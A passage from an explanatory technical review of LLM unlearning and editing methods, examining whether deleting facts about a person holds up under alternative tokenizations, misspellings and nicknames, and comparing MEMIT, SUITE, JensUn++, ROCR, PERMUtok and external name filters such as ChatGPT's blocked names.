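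AUROC measured how well each predictor separated successful tokenizations from failed ones. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, edit distance scored between 0.526 and 0.674 and vector similarity between 0.684 and 0.850, so even the lowest similarity score was above the highest edit distance score. On Real Authors, similarity averaged 0.83 and edit distance averaged 0.66.

Edit distance can give small and large changes in tokenization the same score, as the toy tokenizer shows with "Delgado". The canonical tokenization is a single token. Changing it to Del|gado takes one replacement and one insertion, and dividing these two changes by the length of the longer sequence gives 2 / 2 = 1. Splitting the name into seven letters takes seven changes, and 7 / 7 is also 1. All 12 alternative tokenizations have this maximum distance, although a model will probably read Del|gado far more easily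 than seven separate letters.

Real words behave similarly. Busigin and Pinter split "gender" into g|ender and ge|nder, which are equally far from the single token. In Llama 2-7B, the first split produced almost the same final vector as the whole word, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the model still predicted "equality" as a likely next word. The second split had a similarity of only 0.36, and "equality" was no longer among the top predictions.

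Edit distance also gives every token in a full prompt the same weight, so a new split in "born" counts as much as one in "Delgado", even though the name matters more for finding the person. Later layers retrieve facts from the hidden vector at the end of the name, so two tokenizations with similar vectors there should lead to the same facts. For Real Authors in Llama 3, the average vector similarity was 0.67 for tokenizations that led to the right answer and 0.44 for the others. The average edit distances differed much less, at 0.74 and 0.81.

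Researchers first used this similarity to predict which facts an edit would disturb. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. The more similar the vectors of the two facts, the larger the change tended to be. The rank correlation between similarity and change, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order, was between 0.70 and 0.92 in their main comparison.

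Their figures aren't entirely consistent. For MEMIT in Llama 3, the main comparison gives a correlation of 0.85, but an analysis by layer gives 0.64, apparently for the same pairs and layer. The team also chose pairs with a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation. Both values still indicate a clear association, which the team describes as correlational rather than causal.

Similar vectors should therefore have two opposite effects on recall after an edit. They help the model identify the person, but they also expose the tokenization to more of the edit. After the MEMIT edits in Llama 3, Baser and colleagues found old answers concentrated at higher similarity and new answers at lower similarity, the reverse of what one might expect from greater exposure to the edit.

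This result doesn't fit the representation account well, but there are at least two possible explanations. First, cosine similarity doesn't determine how much of an edit carries over to a variant. In the earlier example, two equally similar variants received 20 and 80 per cent of the edit. Second, the result pools many facts. If the edit failed on some of them, those facts would contribute old answers even for tokenizations very close to the canonical one.

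### What the test changed besides the name

Baser and colleagues retokenized the whole prompt, not just the name. Words after the name can't affect the vector at the name's last token, but they can affect how the model reads the question. A strange split in "was born in" may stop the model from retrieving the birthplace even if it has recognised Jorge Delgado. Retokenizing only the name would probably leave more recall before the edit, but nobody has measured how much would remain afterwards.

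The form of the prompt may also matter. Zheng and colleagues traced the ability to respond sensibly to odd tokenizations to instruction tuning, specifically to training that presents the user's message and the model's reply as separate turns. Llama 3.1 did just as well on their set of TOFU questions when they split the prompts into tokens at random. But the *1984* example is an unfinished sentence for the model to continue. In a normal chat format, models might recall more from alternative tokenizations, both before and after unlearning.

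The choice of methods also limits the result. Five of the six are editing methods, which insert a new answer. The sixth, Locate-then-Unlearn, removes information, but its developers designed it to stop different tasks from interfering with each other, not to delete facts about a person. Baser and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from the main comparison because they think it mostly suppresses answers and does too much damage to other knowledge, though in a separate trial it let fewer old answers through than MEMIT. Gradient ascent, NPO and training on replaced names all fine-tune the model, so the average of 38.6 per cent is weak evidence about them.

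Results from one language may not hold in others. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports large differences in robustness between languages, models and tasks, partly related to how heavily a tokenizer fragments each language. If a model can barely process alternative tokenizations in a language, it would give few of the old answers when tested with them, even if the unlearning had done nothing.

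### Who can choose the tokens

A person who runs a model with public weights can choose how its input is split into tokens, but the user of an ordinary chat service can't.

Baser and colleagues counted more than 395,000 text-generation models with public weights on Hugging Face in August 2026. Someone looking for deleted personal information could use these weights, but so could a regulator checking whether a company has complied with a deletion request. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) notes that models mostly produce canonical sequences in their own output, so alternative tokenizations seldom arise by accident.

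However, chat users can change the tokens indirectly by making a typo or leaving out a capital, as Peleg and colleagues did with "Challenger". The recovery rates for correctly spelled prompts don't apply directly to these cases, because the letters change too.

An example from the toy tokenizer shows how the two effects could be separated. The tokenizer splits the lower-case "delgado" into d|el|gado, while D|el|gado is an alternative tokenization of the correctly capitalized name. The two sequences differ only in their first token. If a model recalled as much from one as from the other after unlearning, the surviving recall would be due to the split and not to the missing capital.

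## How can forgetting be made to cover variants, and what does that cost?

If a model still answers questions about "Delgdo" after unlearning, engineers can include that spelling in the unlearning training, give the model better examples of where forgetting should stop, or change its representation of the person. They can also leave the weights alone and block the name outside the model. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on alternative tokenizations or reworded questions, but hardly ever on name variants.

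### Editing again wherever the old answer returns

Baser and colleagues tried using MEMIT to edit facts in Llama 3 across alternative tokenizations. They edited each fact under its canonical tokenization, then searched for an alternative on which the model still gave the old answer and applied MEMIT to that one too. They repeated the search and edit until the search found nothing or they had done four rounds, counting the first edit.

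To measure the side effects, they paired each of 1,000 edited facts with a fact that should have stayed the same. The ripple effect is the shift in the log-probability of the second fact's original answer, as a multiple of the shift after one edit. In a separate trial on pairs chosen the same way, they fine-tuned all the model's weights for up to 25 steps per fact.

| Change to the model | Recovery rate | Ripple effect |
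|---|---|---|
| One MEMIT edit | 32% | 1.0 |
| Two rounds | 14% | 3.3 |
| Three rounds | 9% | 6.7 |
| Four rounds | 4% | 8.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2 |

Each extra round added at most one tokenization per fact, yet the first extra round more than halved the recovery rate, so the forgetting must have carried over to unedited tokenizations. If the trial used 30 tokenizations per fact, as the main experiment did, the three added ones could account for at most 10 points of the 28-point drop in the rate.

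The first extra round removed 18 points and added 2.3 to the ripple effect, while the second removed only 5 points and added 3.4.

Fine-tuning did better than three rounds of editing on both measures, which is surprising because Baser and colleagues object to the damage fine-tuning does. Many unlearning methods limit this damage by also training on text the model should keep. Their version of fine-tuning didn't, so adding this step might improve its results further.

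The rank-one formula shows why covering one more variant can be so expensive. In the earlier two-dimensional example, variant A had the key (1, 0) and received only 20 per cent of the edit. A second edit, aimed at variant A, has to supply the missing 80 per cent. Let uᵀk be the share of the full change that a key k receives. The first edit has u = (0.2, 0.8), and the second changes this to u = (1.0, 0.8). With C = diag(4, 1), the average squared change across ordinary text is proportional to uᵀCu:

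- after one edit: 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.80
- after two edits: 4 × 1.0² + 0.8² = 4.64

The model now no longer gives the old answer under any of the three forms of the name. But the disturbance to ordinary text is 5.8 times as large, because the second edit has to use the direction that the first mostly avoided.

The trial's figures are hard to translate into practical harm. Baser and colleagues chose pairs of facts whose hidden vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where the damage was likely to be greatest. They also report the ripple effect only in relative terms, so 8.6 times the shift could mean many wrong answers about neighbouring facts or very few.

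The procedure was not tested on misspellings or nicknames. A person usually has few nicknames, and engineers could include the ones they know about. There are too many misspellings to include them all. Ignoring capitals, "Delgado" has 389 misspellings with a single typing error: 7 with a missing letter, 6 with two neighbouring letters swapped, 175 with a wrong letter and 201 with an extra letter. Engineers would have to apply the procedure to a few and rely on the forgetting to carry over to the rest, as it did for tokenizations.

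### Examples of what to keep

Forgetting that covers more forms of a name is more likely to affect other people and things. In the "Challenger" test by Peleg and colleagues, the training data had no examples distinguishing the disaster from the car and the ocean trench.

They built SUITE, a set of training and test questions, to supply such examples. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, the model should forget 25 facts. The training data ask for each fact directly and in reverse, in many wordings. The questions to keep are of four types:

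- **Related subjects**, in 16 steps of increasing distance. The closest concern the same shuttle before the disaster, such as the year of its first flight.
- **The same sentence pattern** with another subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.
- **The same words in another sense**, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep.
- **General knowledge**, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

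Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with a simpler training set that had only direct questions about the disaster and questions about other space missions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B. "Revealed" is the share of the 25 facts that the model gave in answer to at least one test question, and "kept" is the share of correct answers to questions that unlearning should not affect.

| Method | Revealed, simple data | Revealed, SUITE | Kept, simple data | Kept, SUITE |
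|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Better data improved both forgetting and retention for most methods. With NPO, the model forgot far more but retained slightly less. For NPO, changing the data affected forgetting more than most changes of method would have.

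With RMU, the model kept more knowledge after training on SUITE but still revealed every fact. At the highest learning rate that Peleg and colleagues tried, it still revealed 76 per cent of the facts, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with four options, fell from 58.0 to 23.5 per cent, no better than guessing. If RMU mainly reacts to particular tokens, examples of harmless uses of those tokens can reduce false alarms but can't teach the model to recognise the disaster from a description.

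Including questions that reuse words in another sense in the training data for JensUn++ did not improve accuracy on similar test questions. Accuracy was 68 per cent when Peleg and colleagues left them out and 62 per cent when they included them, a difference of three answers on about 50 test questions. They suggest that other questions the model should still answer, such as those about the shuttle's earlier flights, already contained the word "Challenger". The model may only need to see the word in some questions of this kind.

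### How JensUn++ learns to refuse

JensUn++, the method that Peleg and colleagues developed alongside SUITE, trains the model to reply to questions it should forget with a fixed refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." For questions it should still answer, the model is trained to reproduce its original predictions. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

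A model trained only to begin with a refusal may still complete the answer once it has started. JensUn++ therefore places some or all of the true answer before the refusal in half of the training cases. The probability of including i answer tokens is proportional to 1/i. For a three-token answer, the refusal comes at once in 50 per cent of cases, after one token in 27 per cent, after two in 14 per cent and after all three in 9 per cent. When Peleg and colleagues removed this step, the model revealed 48 per cent of the facts instead of none, even though the training loss was close to zero.

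JensUn++ also scales the two parts of the loss so that neither dominates training, and it pairs each question to forget with a similar question to keep. Pairing helped the other methods too. The model trained with GradDiff revealed 40 per cent of the facts without pairing, compared with 4 per cent with it.

After Llama 3.2 3B unlearned all four topics in turn with JensUn++, the share of facts it revealed fell from 95 to 3 per cent. Its accuracy on other questions fell only from 53.2 to 51.6 per cent, but on the most closely related questions it fell from 44.0 to 38.7 per cent. Some of the forgotten knowledge could still be recovered. When Peleg and colleagues retrained unlearned models on the questions they were meant to keep answering, recall of the forgotten facts after JensUn++ rose to 11 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B and to 23 per cent in Ministral 3B, another small model.

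The two celebrity topics are the most relevant to deletion requests, because the model has to forget sensitive details about a person while still recognising that person. Some test questions replace the name with a description, such as "the Apple and Pixar co-founder" for Jobs. They show that forgetting can extend beyond the name, but no question type tests misspellings or nicknames. The comparison of "Challenger" with "challenger" used models trained on the simpler data, so it can't show whether SUITE makes forgetting less sensitive to capitalisation.

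The same design could cover name variants. The questions to forget would use "jorge delgado", "Jorge Delgdo" and any nicknames. The questions to keep would mention Cabo Delgado, other people called Jorge, and misspelled names of people the model should remember. Without those misspelled names, the model might learn to refuse whenever a name contains a typo.

### Turning one person into another

Engineers could change the representation that all forms of a name lead to, instead of training on many forms. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) propose rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), which makes the model process the forgotten person as somebody else. Their main example redirects Stephen King to Donald Trump.

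ROCR edits one matrix in the feed-forward block of one layer, in three steps:

1. Average the key at the last token of the forgotten name over five sentences. This gives k\*.
2. Find the average hidden vector for each of the two people. The difference between these vectors is the change, R, that the block should add when it receives k\*.
3. Change the matrix so that k\* produces this shift, using only directions of the key space that ordinary text leaves almost unused. A matrix P, calculated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, removes all other directions.

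The third step uses a formula that simplifies, for any key k, to

change in the output = R · (k\*ᵀPk) / (1 + k\*ᵀPk\*).

A variant therefore receives a fraction (k\*ᵀPk) / (k\*ᵀPk\*) of the change made to the canonical spelling. This is the fraction for locate-then-edit methods with P in place of C⁻¹, so directions that are common in ordinary text now have no weight instead of a little. A misspelled name is redirected only to the extent that its key shares some unusual direction with the correct name's key, so the method still depends on spelling even though it changes the "concept".

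Ye and colleagues tested ROCR on 200 famous people, asking for facts in four formats. The table shows the average probability that Llama 3 8B gave to the correct answer.

| Question format | Before | Gradient ascent | ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 46.1% | 26.5% | 13.1% |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5% | 39.5% | 31.3% |
| Multiple choice | 71.5% | 57.2% | 54.0% |
| Answer spelled letter by letter | 42.5% | 36.3% | 30.3% |

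ROCR reduced recall more than gradient ascent in every format, but its advantage was small for multiple choice. The correct option still had a probability of 54 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options. ROCR did little damage to other knowledge, lowering the probability of correct answers by at most 8 per cent of its original value in Llama 3. It took 21 seconds per person, compared with nearly eight minutes for gradient ascent.

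The edit worked best in fairly early layers. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has not yet formed the concept in the very first layers and has already begun to recall facts in later ones. Name variants could make the layer harder to choose, since the best layer for "Delgado" might be too early for Del|g|d|o.

The paper has no separate test of name variants, but some of its fill-in-the-blank questions use the fuller name "Stephen Edwin King". In one example, the redirected model continued "Stephen Edwin King (born September 21, 1947) is an American" with Trump's occupations. Forgetting seems to have extended to this fuller name, though it still begins with "Stephen" and ends with "King". One example isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and a pseudonym like Richard Bachman would be a harder test.

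Replacing one person with another also creates false statements. After redirection, the model named *The Art of the Deal* as King's first published novel and placed his childhood home in Queens. Someone who asks a company to delete facts about them would probably not want the model to invent others. Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the name to a vector that triggers a refusal. This avoided a false biography and reduced recall even more on some tasks, but the results varied more between question formats.

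### Disturbing the name during training

PERMU, the noise-based method of Wang and colleagues, also targets the name. Asked which sport Lionel Messi plays, a normal model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.83. With noise on his name, that probability falls below 0.01 and words like "the" take the top places. The training target combines the two sets of predictions:

target = p(disturbed name) − 0.1 · p(normal name).

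This helped with reworded questions. On the Harry Potter questions in Llama 2-7B, the ROUGE score for reworded versions was 67.2 after PERMU and at least 84.4 after every other method. But recall stayed high when names were replaced, and a faster version of PERMU that disturbs all the tokens of the name did no better, with a score of 88.2.

Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025), in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, adapted PERMU to personal data. Their version, PERMUtok, replaces the tokens of a name with similarly spelled ones. In the setting they preferred, the replacement starts with the same letter and differs by one change, such as "Mary" for "Mark".

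PERMUtok uses the altered name to produce the predictions that the model should imitate, while the model in training appears to receive the correct name. This therefore trains the model to treat the canonical spelling as if it were unfamiliar. It doesn't directly train the model to forget facts under a misspelling.

Parii and colleagues tested the method on invented people with phone numbers, diseases, bank details and other personal data. Llama 3.1 8B still revealed the data it was meant to forget in answer to 0.5 per cent of direct questions and 1.2 per cent of reworded ones. Its combined score for other knowledge was 0.55, compared with 0.69 for a model that had never learned that data.

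One test uses only the person's first name in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that revealed correct data.

| Model and method | People to forget | People to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, never trained on the people to forget | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PERMUtok | 0.9 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PERMU | 1.4 | 13.9 |
| Llama 2-7B, never trained on the people to forget | 2.0 | 13.1 |
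| Llama 2-7B, PERMUtok | 2.0 | 17.2 |
| Llama 2-7B, gradient ascent with training on data to keep | 9.2 | 10.6 |

The column for people to remember gives a rough baseline for recall before unlearning, which the alias tests in earlier studies lacked. A first name alone drew out correct data only about 13 per cent of the time. Forgetting with PERMUtok carried over well to first names, since the rate for forgotten people was no higher than in a model that had never learned about them. Gradient ascent in Llama 2-7B did much worse. With full names, the model revealed data about forgotten people less than half as often as about the others, but with first names the rates were almost equal.

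These numbers are small, since 0.9 per cent is probably about two prompts. A first name also keeps part of the canonical spelling, so the result doesn't extend to nicknames that use different words. Parii and colleagues did not test misspelled names.

### Blocking the name outside the model

A company that hosts a model can add a filter that checks prompts and answers for certain names. Like a search engine, the filter uses a list of spellings, which the model's weights don't contain. It matches letters, so tokenization doesn't matter.

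In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, listed six, including David Mayer, Brian Hood and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. The AI Incident Database attributes the errors to hard-coded filters. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, "Brian Hood" had triggered the error a year and a half earlier, about a month after an Australian mayor of that name threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. OpenAI confirmed that its internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters.

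The filter blocked the name regardless of whom it referred to. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* points out that "David Mayer" is harder to tie to one individual than the names of well-known law professors. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who changed their own name to David Mayer in ChatGPT, which then refused to acknowledge it. None of these reports systematically tests misspellings.

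Some variants are easy to add to a filter. Software can convert all text to lower case and remove accents before comparing names, which covers "JORGE DELGADO". Engineers can also list known nicknames and transliterations, although a name like Gaddafi's may need more than a hundred entries. Typing errors are harder because the filter has to catch spellings that nobody has listed. The usual solution is fuzzy matching, which blocks any spelling within a set number of letter changes from the listed name.

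Suppose a man named Jon Hall has asked for deletion, and Jon Hill is another person. The table compares an exact filter with one that also matches names with one missing, extra or wrong letter.

| Name typed | Person meant | Letter changes | Exact filter | Fuzzy filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Hall | Jon Hall | 0 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Jon Hal | Jon Hall | 1 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Jon Hlal | Jon Hall | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
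| Jonny Hall | Jon Hall | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Jon Hill | Jon Hill | 1 | Allowed | Blocked |

A filter for "Jon Hall" that allows a one-letter difference blocks a common typo but also everybody called Jon Hill, John Hall or Jon Ball. It still misses the nickname "Jonny" and the typo "Hlal", whose swapped letters count as two changes. Allowing a two-letter difference would catch both but block many more people.

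The number of questions a fuzzy filter wrongly blocks depends on how often users ask about people with similar names. Suppose that each month users ask 1,000 questions about Jon Hall, 50 of which misspell his name by one letter, and 2,000 about people whose names are one letter away from his. An exact filter misses the 50 misspelled questions. A fuzzy filter that allows one wrong letter catches them but also blocks the 2,000, so two thirds of the questions it blocks are about the wrong person.

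Long and unusual names cause fewer such errors, since few real names are close to "Jorge Delgado". A filter could therefore allow more changes in longer names, or use the surrounding words to decide who is meant. Parii and colleagues tried fuzzy matching to detect leaked personal data in a model's answers, but it either produced too many false positives or hardly differed from exact matching, so they went back to exact matching.

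A filter also misses answers that don't contain the name. If a user asks when the mayor of a certain town was born, the model can give the date without naming the mayor. The knowledge remains in the weights, and the filter works only where the company has installed it. Willison notes that the errors affected only the consumer versions of ChatGPT, not OpenAI's API for developers.

Such a filter isn't part of the released weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Retraining, editing and redirection change the weights, so their effects remain in every copy, including any damage to the model's information about other people.
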